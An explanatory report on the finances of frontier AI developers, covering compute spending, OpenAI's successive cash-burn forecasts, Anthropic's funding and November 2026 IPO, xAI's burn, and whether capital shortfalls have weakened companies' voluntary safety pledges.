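# Capital Shortfalls and Safety Commitments at Frontier AI Developers

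## What frontier developers spend money on and what they have promised

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Examples are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, Google DeepMind and xAI. These companies need far more money than most software firms because their products run on very large numbers of specialised chips, and some of them have needed much more than they forecast. They have also made public promises about the dangers of the technology, such as to test models before release or to stop training if certain dangers appear. The people who fund these companies may have reasons to want those promises loosened. The record is mixed on whether shortages of money have in fact loosened them.

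### Where the money goes

Most of the money goes to compute, meaning computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. To train a model, developers run chips for weeks or months on huge quantities of text and other data, adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. They also need compute to run the finished model each time someone asks it for something, which engineers call inference. Unlike an ordinary software company, which can add a customer at almost no cost, a frontier developer needs chip time for every answer, including answers to users who pay nothing.

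Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, broke down the spending of three developers. It estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on research and training compute and $2.7 billion on inference, which together made up about 70% of the total. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai spent 57% and 62% of their totals on compute, according to their share-listing documents. The Anthropic figures come from press reports of a company projection, and Epoch AI calls them somewhat speculative.

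Anthropic has since disclosed its compute spending in the prospectus for its November 2026 IPO. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of the year, less than a third of which went to serving customers. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* attributes most of this spending to experiments and other development work rather than to training the released model. A developer's compute bill therefore depends heavily on how much research it chooses to do, and less than one might expect on how many customers it has.

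Staff are a large expense, but they cost far less than compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $4 billion on inference and $1 billion on staff between August and December 2025, when GPT-5 was its main model, against revenue of $6 billion.

A typical data centre drawing one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs $38 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and servers make up 60% of its total cost of ownership. Developers have mostly rented this capacity. Anthropic's capital spending was only $482 million in the first half of 2026 (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*), though the company now plans to buy the chips itself for some sites.

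Computing capacity costs more when rented at short notice. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill reached $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026) reports that $5 billion of this was for short-term capacity, at markedly higher prices than Anthropic pays under multi-year contracts. A developer therefore has to forecast its needs years ahead. If the forecast is too low, it pays a premium for whatever capacity is left, and if the forecast is too high, it pays for idle chips. Forecasting is hard because spending grows so quickly. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by You, puts the company's compute spending for 2023 at $433 million. When spending quadruples every year, a forecast that has the trend right but the timing off by six months is wrong by a factor of two.

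### Five measures that reports confuse

Suppose a developer takes in $10 billion from customers in a year. It pays $12 billion for compute and $3 billion for wages and everything else, and it gives its staff shares worth another $4 billion. It began the year with $2 billion in the bank and raises $20 billion from investors. It signs a contract for an extra $50 billion of compute, payable in five equal yearly instalments from next year.

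| Measure | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Outlay | All cash paid out over the period, before subtracting revenue | $15bn |
| Cash burn | Cash paid out minus cash taken in, leaving new funding aside | $5bn |
| Operating loss | Running expenses minus revenue under accounting rules, including expenses that use no cash, such as share awards | $9bn |
| Compute commitment | Capacity the company has contracted to buy or lease in future years | $50bn |
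| Capital raised | Money received from investors and lenders | $20bn |

A headline could report any of these five figures as "what the company is spending" or "what it lost". The developer ends the year with $17 billion in cash. Its runway, the time until it runs out of cash at its current burn, is more than three years. The new contract will add $10 billion a year to its spending. Unless revenue grows, burn will rise to $15 billion a year and the runway will shrink to a little over one year. This year's burn and operating loss don't reflect that change.

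Reported figures for OpenAI's 2025 loss range from $8 billion to nearly $39 billion. In November 2025, *OpenAI says it plans to report stunning annual losses through 2028* (Smith, 2025) gave a "net loss" of $9 billion, calculated by subtracting $22 billion of planned spending from $13 billion of sales. The audited accounts for that year later came to light through Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. TechSpot reports that they show an operating loss of $20.92 billion and a net loss of nearly $39 billion, but warns that the net loss is misleading. Without restructuring charges and other non-cash items, the loss was $8 billion, according to Asianet Newsable (2026).

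Tully reports that Anthropic lost $80 billion in the first half of 2026, even though its operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash. Nearly all of the loss came from notes that convert into shares. As the company's value rose, so did the recorded value of what it owed the noteholders, and accounting rules count that rise as a loss though no cash leaves the company. In the third quarter, Anthropic had a net loss of $23.3 billion, which Rubio-Licht (2026), in *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*, attributed largely to computing costs. That can't be right, because computing cost $9.9 billion against revenue of $17 billion, and the operating loss was only $567 million.

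Capital raised misleads about spending in a different way, because a company may keep the money. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic had raised $141 billion by late October 2026 and still had $131 billion of it.

Developers' largest financial commitments are for compute, and the due dates matter as much as the totals. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of the total, which is mostly but not entirely for computing, falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Tully examined $630 billion of these contracts and found that Anthropic must pay 70% by value whether or not it uses the capacity. By contrast, Rubio-Licht notes from the filing that most of Anthropic's revenue depends on usage, and much of it is not under long-term contract.

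### What counts as a shortfall

A financing shortfall is the gap between the cash a company's plan requires and the funding it has secured:

*shortfall = (planned outlay − expected revenue, summed over the years of the plan) − (cash in hand + further funding already secured)*

Suppose the invented developer now has a two-year plan to spend $25 billion a year, two thirds more than before. If revenue stays at $10 billion a year, the plan needs $30 billion beyond revenue. The company has $17 billion, so the shortfall is $13 billion. If revenue doubles to $20 billion a year, the plan needs only $10 billion beyond revenue, and there is no shortfall. Higher spending doesn't make a company more dependent on funders if customers pay for it, so a report that a developer's costs have exceeded its forecast is incomplete without its revenue.

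Whether OpenAI has enough cash also depends on how many years the plan covers. It held more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September 2026, according to 杨 (2026) in *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*, a summary of reporting by The Information. That is more than twice the $40 billion it expects to burn in 2027, but far less than the $278 billion that a July presentation forecast for 2026 to 2030, a figure given by Dina (2026) in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'*.

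### Who provides the money

Young companies usually raise money first from venture investors, who buy shares in private companies and hope to sell them later for more. Sovereign funds, which invest a state's money, join the same funding rounds, and their governments may want data centres or access to models as well as a return. A large enough company can sell shares to the public by listing on a stock exchange. Dina reports that Anthropic listed in November 2026 and raised more than $100 billion.

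Cloud and chip companies are more unusual investors because they also supply the developers. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) describes a typical deal, in which Amazon invested $5 billion, with an option for up to $20 billion more, and Anthropic agreed to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's compute over the following decade. Even if Amazon invests the full amount, it stands to receive four times as much in sales. OpenAI has a similar relationship with Microsoft, a major shareholder. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

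Lenders want predictable repayment, which a fast-growing company with a short history can't easily offer. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains how suppliers address this problem. A company created for the purpose borrows $34.5 billion from investors led by funds that the asset manager Apollo runs, buys chips designed by Google, and leases them to Anthropic for five years, using the rent to repay the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can have the chips sold, and Broadcom, which profits when more of these chips go into use, makes up most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. Most of that protected debt pays 5.75% interest, while the unprotected $4.5 billion, which is also repaid last, pays 8.5%. OpenAI has no rating from the major credit agencies, which Dina notes makes borrowing expensive for it.

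Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory have rich parent companies, so they don't need to raise money from outside investors, but they compete with their parents' other businesses for chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI compute, and guesses that each laboratory uses roughly half of its parent's share. The parents' funds are also limited. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at five of the largest technology companies, including both parents, would exceed the cash from their operations within months.

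### Five kinds of safety pledge

A safety pledge is a public commitment about AI risk that a company makes voluntarily and can usually change on its own. Many pledges are now in documents called frontier safety frameworks, which set out how a company will find and handle catastrophic risks. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, and notes that most such measures remain voluntary.

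The simplest kind of pledge is to provide resources for safety work, such as a share of compute or a research team. Executives set budgets and can cut these resources without announcing it, so outsiders may learn of a broken promise only from departing staff.

In a stop condition, a developer promises to halt training or release if stated dangers appear or safeguards are missing. When tests show that a model has reached a given level of danger, protections of a given strength must be in place, or work pauses. The developer can rewrite the condition later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the companies hedged the decision to pause with phrases like "may consider" and left unclear who had the final say.

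A developer can also rewrite a promise to test models before release, since it generally chooses the tests and sets the pass mark. Stelling and colleagues describe a California statute, SB-53, that requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, or about $1 million every twelve minutes. Fining a company for breaking its own framework also does little to stop it from writing a weaker one. The European Union's Code of Practice is stricter because it requires a framework to meet set criteria.

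Ownership and governance promises, which concern who controls the company, are the hardest to undo because they usually sit in legal documents that only formal votes can amend. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a trust, whose members have no financial stake, with the power to elect a majority of the board. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, and business partners, including suppliers who invest, mainly hold non-voting shares. However, Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

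A company that pledges outside scrutiny agrees to give auditors or independent researchers access to its models and records. The company decides whom to admit and on what terms, and it can decline to renew the access unless a law requires it.

Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve frameworks a median score of 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34%. They graded the written frameworks, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework. They also found vague wording, which makes the promises harder to track, because a company that has promised to act "as appropriate" can relax its practice without changing the text.

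### From forecast error to changed pledge

Money troubles might weaken a developer's safety pledges through a chain of events. First, the developer underestimates its costs or overestimates its revenue, so its plan needs more cash than it has secured. Funders can see that the developer would be in a poor position without a deal, so they ask for more in return for their money. To satisfy them, or to earn revenue sooner, the developer drops or softens a pledge that costs money or delays a product.

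Any of these steps can fail to lead to the next. A company may spend far more than it forecast and still have no shortfall, because its revenue also exceeded the forecast or because it had raised more than it needed. OpenAI's cash burn for 2026 is about 80% above its earlier forecast, but it still has a lot of cash.

A developer that is short of capital loses little bargaining power when funders are competing to lend. Epoch AI found nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was running below $9 billion a year. It concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth in compute. But Broadcom or Google backed most of that debt, which suggests that a developer may escape dependence on lenders by depending more on suppliers. And funders are not always so eager. In December 2026, OpenAI was giving investors extra time to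 join a $20 billion round that it had already scaled back.

Funders with strong bargaining power may also use it without asking the developer to weaken safety. They can ask for a lower share price, a larger stake or a bigger supply contract instead, and some may want more caution because a serious accident would damage their investment. If they do ask the developer to weaken safety, governance rules may block the change.

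Developers also change their pledges for reasons unrelated to a shortage of money, such as a rival's progress, government pressure or a new view of the risks. Anthropic withdrew its central safety pledge even though it was raising money far faster than it was spending it.

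## How OpenAI's forecasts of its cash needs changed

OpenAI has raised its estimate of the money it needs at almost every stage of its history. The estimates from its first years come from emails and private notes, many of which became public because Elon Musk, one of the founders, sued the company. For 2025 and 2026, press reports give year-by-year forecasts, so readers can see how the forecast for a given year changed.

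### The early estimates

In late 2015, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's chief executive and president, planned to raise $100 million. Elon Musk thought the number would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending. According to Fortune (2024), he told them to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't provide. They announced $1 billion but said they expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years, so the figure was not a forecast of costs.

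In a post about its corporate structure, OpenAI (2024) counts $137 million in cash donations, plus cloud computing credits and discounts worth at least $50 million each from Microsoft and Google and $1.8 million from Amazon. Together, these come to only about a quarter of the pledge. OpenAI puts Musk's share at less than $45 million. Musk testified to roughly $38 million, including rent for the office, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

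At first the founders didn't think hardware would be the main expense. Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who led much of the research, wrote to Musk in February 2016 that powerful ideas came from top people and that massive clusters of machines played "a less important role". By June 2017, after work on a system that played the video game Dota 2, he was asking for ten times as many chips within a month or two. OpenAI (2024) published these emails in a second post, along with one from July 2017 in which Sutskever wrote that expanding from 600 chips to 5,000 would cost at most $12 million, plus $5 million to $6 million in running costs over the next year. Spending would then have to grow exponentially, but he thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware". OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most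 economically valuable work.

A forecast in the same email probably helped keep that number down. Sutskever expected hardware for this kind of AI to become ten times faster every year for four or five years, which would make it 10,000 times faster after four years.

Brockman's notes from November 2017, which appear in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), put the need for 2018 at no more than $150 million and add that more dollars "wouldn't make us move faster". The founders told Musk that they would eventually have to raise a total of $10 billion, which he thought impossible. These figures, from 2017 documents that OpenAI has published, are hard to reconcile with its first reply to Musk's lawsuit, which said that the founders had understood by 2017 that they would need "billions of dollars per year" (OpenAI, 2024).

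OpenAI set out to raise $100 million in 2018 and raised just under $50 million, according to The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017*. Musk had been donating $5 million a quarter, but he stopped during talks in which he wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. Altman testified that the organisation then had "an extremely short runway of cash". OpenAI's lawyer told the jury in opening statements that Musk had used his promises of funding to bully the other founders (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Musk gave another reason in an email from the time, saying he would not pay for what might turn into somebody else's start-up. The founders refused him control while they were short of money, and another donor, Reid Hoffman, covered salaries.

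In December 2018 Altman wrote to Musk that OpenAI should have enough money for about two years, "even with aggressive growth". Nine days later Musk wrote to the founders that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that the work "needs billions per year immediately or forget it". Altman was describing how long the cash would last, while Musk was describing how much OpenAI would need to compete with Google. Musk was much closer about the amount needed, though he also gave OpenAI no chance of mattering without a dramatic change.

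When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, it estimated that it would have to raise about $10 billion to build AGI. By December 2024, it was saying publicly that it "once again" needed more capital than it had imagined. *OpenAI projects $50 billion spending on computing power this year, Brockman says* (Rooprai, 2026) reports Brockman's May 2026 testimony that annual compute costs had grown from about $30 million in 2017 to an expected $50 billion in 2026. The expected compute cost for 2026 alone was five times the total that OpenAI had estimated in 2019 it would need to raise.

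### What the lawsuit settled

Musk accused OpenAI and its leaders of abandoning the charity he had funded. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, and on 18 May a nine-person jury rejected his claims after two hours of deliberation. Fortune (2026) reports that the jury found Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing and did not decide whether his complaint had merit. The jury's role was advisory, as DW explains, but the judge accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. Musk then announced an appeal, according to The Decoder (2026).

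No court has therefore ruled on whether OpenAI's need for capital justified its change of structure. The evidence from the case also needs some care, because OpenAI's defence was stronger if donations could never have paid for its work, and OpenAI chose which emails to post on its website. OpenAI (2025) also disputed the donations, arguing in its motion for summary judgment that Musk had not made the cash gifts himself and so could not sue over them. But the cost estimates are good evidence of what the founders believed, because they come from messages written at the time, before the lawsuit, and Musk's own emails support the main point.

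### Successive forecasts of the same years

The record is more systematic from 2025 onwards. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* gives three sets of forecasts, identified by the date OpenAI made them and all first reported by The Information. The Information added new figures for 2026 and 2027 in December 2026. The table shows cash burn in billions of dollars, and a plus sign marks a year in which OpenAI expected to take in more cash than it paid out.

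| Year | Early 2025 | Autumn 2025 | Early 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7 | 9 | 8 (result) | – |
| 2026 | 8 | 17 | 25 | 45 |
| 2027 | 20 | 35 | 57 | 40 |
| 2028 | 11 | 47 | 85 | not reported |
| 2029 | +12 | 8 | 51 | not reported |
| 2030 | +41 | +38 | +39 | not reported |
| Total, 2026–2030 | +14 | 69 | 179 | not reported |

OpenAI's forecast of its 2026 cash burn rose more than fivefold in under two years. Its forecast for 2028 rose from $11 billion to $85 billion in about a year. At the start of 2025, OpenAI expected to generate a small surplus over the five years from 2026 to 2030. A year later, it expected to burn $179 billion over the same period.

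In that time, OpenAI kept expecting to generate about $40 billion in cash in 2030, even as it planned to burn more before then. The improvement in cash flow it forecast between 2029 and 2030 therefore grew, from $29 billion in the early 2025 forecast to $90 billion in the early 2026 forecast.

Some reports described these sums as spending. For example, *OpenAI says spending to rise to $115 billion through 2029* (Wong, 2025) used that word for the autumn 2025 total, which was cash burn.

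### Where OpenAI did as well as it forecast, or better

OpenAI's forecasts for the current year were fairly accurate until 2026. It burned about $8 billion in 2025, between the $7 billion it forecast early that year and the $9 billion it forecast in the autumn. Revenue was $13.1 billion, about $100 million above forecast. The large revisions were to forecasts for later years, when OpenAI planned to be several times bigger.

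OpenAI burned only $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to 杨. Spread evenly over the year, the $25 billion forecast would have meant more than $6 billion a quarter. To reach $45 billion for the year, OpenAI would have to burn an average of nearly $14 billion in each of the remaining three quarters.

Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that OpenAI lowered its projected cash burn for 2026 to 2030 from about $305 billion in May 2026 to $278 billion in July. If the early 2026 and May forecasts are comparable, the total had risen by $126 billion between them, and the July revision reversed about a fifth of that increase.

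Burn also depends on revenue, so adding forecast revenue to forecast burn gives a rough estimate of how much OpenAI planned to spend. The estimate is rough because the revenue a company books in a year differs somewhat from the cash it receives. Figures are in billions of dollars.

| | Autumn 2025 | Early 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue forecast for 2026 | 30 | 30 | 35 |
| Burn forecast for 2026 | 17 | 25 | 45 |
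| Implied outlay in 2026 | 47 | 55 | 80 |
| Revenue forecast for 2027 | 60 | 62 | 105 |
| Burn forecast for 2027 | 35 | 57 | 40 |
| Implied outlay in 2027 | 95 | 119 | 145 |

The widely reported 80% jump in cash burn for 2026 therefore corresponds to a rise of about 45% in planned spending. OpenAI is spending about $25 billion more than it planned early in the year, and revenue from customers is covering about $5 billion of that increase.

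OpenAI now expects to burn $17 billion less in 2027 than it forecast in early 2026, although it plans to pay out about $26 billion more. Forecast burn for 2026 and 2027 together has barely changed, rising from $82 billion to $85 billion. The new forecast depends on revenue tripling in 2027. If OpenAI paid out as much as it now plans but took in only the $62 billion that it forecast in early 2026, it would burn $83 billion in 2027 alone. The burn would probably be lower than that, since fewer customers would need less compute, but OpenAI can't cancel all of its costs.

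### Plans for compute

OpenAI's compute totals have moved differently from its cash burn forecasts. In November 2025, Altman said the company was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026, it gave investors a spending target of around $600 billion by 2030, which Stan describes as a reset that OpenAI presented as moderation. Part of the drop may come from the shorter period, and a spending target differs from a sum of announced deals.

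The July presentation then put computing power and infrastructure at about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030, 43% above the February target of $600 billion. Stan warns that the February figure covered compute alone, so some of the gap could come from the wider definition. Two other figures from 2026 fall between these. The internal documents behind the early 2026 forecast gave $665 billion for training and running models through 2030, and 杨 reports that OpenAI put the cost of its compute agreements through 2030 at about $750 billion. The four figures may each count something different, so they don't necessarily show a steady climb. But the July total is the highest of the four, and nothing in the reports suggests that OpenAI was planning to buy less.

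Between May and July, OpenAI's projected burn fell even though its compute plans had grown since February. Stan attributes the fall to partners financing much of the construction. If a partner borrows the money for a data centre, OpenAI pays little until it starts to use the building, and then it pays over many years. Its projected burn through 2030 excludes any payments due after that year. Higher expected sales would also reduce projected burn, and OpenAI's revenue forecast for 2030 rose from about $200 billion in autumn 2025 to $350 billion in the July presentation. A lower burn forecast can therefore reflect lower running costs, higher expected sales, or partners paying for construction upfront.

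### Why the forecasts rose

Training costs have had a large effect on the forecasts. OpenAI expected to spend more than $9 billion on training in 2025, about $2 billion over budget, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* (2025). In autumn 2025 it thought training might cost $19 billion in 2026, but a few months later it budgeted $32 billion for that year. That $13 billion increase is larger than the $8 billion rise in its forecast cash burn for 2026 over the same period. Revenue expectations for the year had not changed, so OpenAI must have cut or deferred some other payments. It expects training to account for nearly $440 billion of the $665 billion in its early 2026 plan.

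Serving customers also cost more than OpenAI expected. When demand for ChatGPT and for its paid programming interface exceeded its forecasts in 2025, it had to buy extra capacity at short notice and at higher prices, and its inference costs quadrupled over the year. Its adjusted gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, fell from 40% in 2024 to 33%, against a target of 46%. On revenue of $13.1 billion, that 13-point shortfall was worth about $1.7 billion. OpenAI has since lowered its longer-term target as well, from 70% by 2029 to a range of 52% to 67%.

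OpenAI also decided to own more of its equipment. The autumn 2025 plan included nearly $100 billion by 2030 for data centres and custom chips, which the company hoped would reduce its dependence on cloud providers and eventually its costs. This spending would increase cash burn before it produced any savings. The plan also set aside about $20 billion in additional share awards for staff, but these account for little of the burn.

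杨 attributes the jump in late 2026 to large compute contracts and hardware development, including a custom AI chip code-named Jalapeno and a consumer device. The reports do not break down the extra $20 billion by cause.

Not all of the revisions look like forecasting errors. OpenAI made emergency purchases of capacity because it misjudged demand, but the unexpected demand also brought in extra revenue. The increase in its training budget from $19 billion to $32 billion in a few months looks more like a change of plan, since OpenAI could have kept to the smaller budget and trained smaller models or run fewer experiments. It may have felt that competition left it no choice. The distinction matters less to a funder, because OpenAI needs the cash either way.

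### How reliable the figures are

Nearly all the forecasts since 2025 were leaked. The Decoder's early 2026 figures come from internal financial documents that The Information obtained. OpenAI reportedly gave the autumn 2025 projections to its investors, though Wong notes that The Information didn't explain how or when. The Financial Times took the $278 billion and $856 billion figures from a presentation OpenAI prepared for a computing deal. The December 2026 figures come from people familiar with the company's finances, and trend's *OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not commented at first. Dina adds that, according to the Financial Times, OpenAI gave investors the same forecast, which is some confirmation.

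Even the "public" $600 billion target is less official than it sounds, because Rooprai attributes it to a source familiar with the matter. By contrast, Brockman gave the $50 billion figure for 2026 compute under oath, and OpenAI published the donation totals and the early emails.

Yearly cash burn in the autumn 2025 forecast adds up to $116 billion for 2025 to 2029, close to the $115 billion total that The Information reported, so a copying mistake is unlikely. But OpenAI prepared these forecasts for people whose money or computing capacity it wanted, and it has not published the assumptions behind them.

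## The funding record at Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and smaller developers

Like OpenAI, Anthropic spent far more than it planned, but its revenue also exceeded its forecasts, and it now holds more cash than it can quickly use. xAI and DeepMind became parts of richer companies. Several smaller developers stopped competing at the frontier, and the cost of training models explains some of those exits better than others.

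### Anthropic's 2023 plan

In spring 2023 Anthropic, founded two years earlier by former OpenAI researchers, was showing investors a pitch deck that the news site TechCrunch obtained. Slashdot's *Inside Google-Backed Anthropic's $5 Billion, 4-Year Plan To Take on OpenAI* summarises TechCrunch's report. Anthropic wanted to raise up to $5 billion over the next two years and enter more than a dozen industries. (The four years in the headline seem to refer to the wider plan.) The company expected to spend $1 billion within 18 months on a single model, provisionally named Claude-Next and intended to be ten times more capable than the best AI of the day.

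Anthropic also argued in the deck that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. The argument gave investors a reason to hurry, but it implied that Anthropic would have to keep up with its richest rival's spending.

Anthropic attracted funding quickly. Google had already invested $300 million in late 2022 for an estimated 10% stake, and in September 2023 Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion, according to Fortune (2023). Amazon's commitment could cover up to four fifths of the two-year target.

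Reuters' *Anthropic sees revenue potentially soaring to $34.5 billion in 2027* reports, citing The Information, that Anthropic burned $5.6 billion in 2024. That was more than the $5 billion it had planned to raise over two years. Its operating expenses reached $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the amended prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

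Anthropic's funding rounds grew even faster than its costs. It raised $13 billion in September 2025 after originally planning to raise about $3.5 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Banks on Increased AI Demand for 28% Growth Jump*. It raised another $30 billion in February 2026. In May it raised $65 billion more at a valuation of $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026, 28 times the 2023 target. That multiple greatly overstates how wrong the plan was, because Anthropic had used only about $10 billion, twice the target. Most of the other $131 billion reflects how much investors were willing to give and how much Anthropic expects to spend later.

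### Anthropic's revenue forecasts

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023 and $386 million in 2024. 金融界's *Anthropic IPO招股书曝光 2025财年营收达45.9亿美元* (2026) reports revenue of $4.59 billion in 2025, and Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026) reports $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Revenue in the third quarter was another $17 billion.

Anthropic's early revenue forecasts were fairly accurate. In autumn 2023 it told investors that its annualised revenue (current monthly revenue multiplied by twelve) was $100 million and would reach $500 million by the end of 2024. Three months later it raised that forecast to more than $850 million, according to Reuters' *Anthropic forecasts more than $850m in annualized revenue rate by 2024-end* (2023). If annualised revenue had grown by a steady percentage each month from $100 million to $850 million over that period, Anthropic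 would have taken in about $400 million during 2024, close to what it reported.

From 2025 onwards the forecasts fell behind. The table gives revenue in billions of dollars.

| Year | Early 2025, base case | Early 2025, optimistic | Summer 2025, optimistic | Early 2026, optimistic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 4.7 | – | 4.6 |
| 2026 | not reported | not reported | 15.2 | 18 | 33.3 (nine months) |
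| 2027 | 12 | 34.5 | 38.9 | 55 | – |
| 2028 | not reported | not reported | 70 | not reported | – |

Reuters gives the base case, and Victor and Palazzolo's *Anthropic Projects Soaring Growth to $34.5 Billion in 2027 Revenue* gives the optimistic figure for 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* gives the summer figures, which Muppidi's *Anthropic Projects $70 Billion in Revenue, $17 Billion in Cash Flow* describes as Anthropic's most optimistic projections.

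Anthropic's 2025 revenue was more than double the base case it had given investors early that year. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was almost twice its most optimistic forecast for the full year. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that Anthropic projected $10.9 billion of revenue and $559 million of operating profit for the second quarter of 2026. The results were higher, at $11.6 billion and $974 million.

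Anthropic was no better at predicting when it would stop burning cash. In early 2025 it expected to stop in 2027. Muppidi's *Anthropic Hikes 2026 Revenue Forecast 20%* reports that a year later it delayed the date to 2028 because its expenses were growing faster than its revenue. But its operations generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, after using $1.5 billion in the same months of 2025. Anthropic warned in the prospectus that it expects further losses, so it may burn cash again.

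### How Anthropic made two errors and had no shortfall

Anthropic underestimated both the capital its strategy would need and the revenue it would bring in. Higher revenue doesn't necessarily offset higher capital needs, because if a company loses money on each sale, unexpected demand increases its shortfall. Anthropic was in that position in 2024. The Decoder puts its gross margin that year at minus 94%, meaning it paid $1.94 in server costs for every dollar of sales.

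By 2026, higher sales were helping Anthropic cover its computing costs. In the last quarter of 2025, it took in less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing infrastructure, both for research and for serving customers. In the second quarter of 2026 it took in $2.08, according to Tully. The figure fell to about $1.70 in the third quarter.

Anthropic's operating expenses for the first nine months of 2026 came to about $34.5 billion, and its revenue covered nearly all of them. If revenue had kept to the $18 billion forecast for the year, it would have reached no more than about $13.5 billion by the end of September, roughly $21 billion short of those expenses. Anthropic had begun the year with $20.3 billion in cash and short-term investments. The true gap would have been smaller, since fewer customers would have needed less compute and some expenses, such as share awards, use no cash,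 but Anthropic would still have depended on that year's funding rounds to pay its bills.

The low revenue forecasts probably also raised costs, because Anthropic had little reason to reserve enough chips for twice the sales it expected. It blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on expensive short-term compute. That explanation is incomplete, because Anthropic would have made an operating profit without the $2 billion of non-cash charges it booked that quarter for matching its employees' charitable donations. OpenAI had also paid extra for emergency capacity in 2025, but its revenue had exceeded forecasts by much less.

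Almost all of Anthropic's new cash came from investors, though. Its cash and short-term investments rose by about $102 billion in the first half of 2026, to $122 billion, while Tully puts its free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, at only $3.45 billion. Fast-growing sales presumably made investors more willing to provide money, so the revenue error helped Anthropic both pay its costs and attract capital.

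Anthropic made its long-term compute commitments on the assumption that revenue growth will continue, but growth could easily fall short. Revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second, and price cuts and contractual discounts took about $600 million off that growth. Five customers account for about a quarter of sales. Nearly half of revenue comes through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic for the same users.

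### What the November 2026 share offering raised

Reported totals for Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) range from $81.3 billion to $119.5 billion. All are correct, but they count different things. Every buyer paid $83 a share, so readers can recalculate the totals from the share counts that Anthropic (2026) published when the sale closed.

| Part of the sale | Shares, millions | Amount |
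|---|---|---|
| Public offering as first priced | 980 | $81.3bn |
| Extra shares that the banks had an option to buy | 147 | $12.2bn |
| Public offering in full | 1,127 | $93.5bn |
| Private sale to seven chip and cloud companies | 313 | $26.0bn |
| Everything | 1,440 | $119.5bn |

IANS's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), published before the banks used their option, gives a fourth figure, $107.3 billion, which is the sum of the private sale and the offering as first priced. Existing shareholders sold about $2 billion of the shares, so Anthropic received $117.6 billion before fees.

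Added to the $131 billion it already had, that gives Anthropic close to $250 billion. Its commitments for the twelve months from September 2026 come to $70.7 billion, so it has no near-term shortfall even if growth stops. Its commitments through 2045 are more than three times its cash, and covering them will require future revenue or further funding.

The private buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. They supplied more than a fifth of the money in exchange for non-voting shares.

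### xAI

Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, in 2023. Bloomberg reported in June 2025 that the company expected to burn about $13 billion that year, on revenue of around $500 million. In January 2026, Bloomberg reported from internal documents that xAI had burned $7.8 billion in the first nine months of 2025. At that pace it would have burned $10.4 billion over the full year, less than it had forecast.

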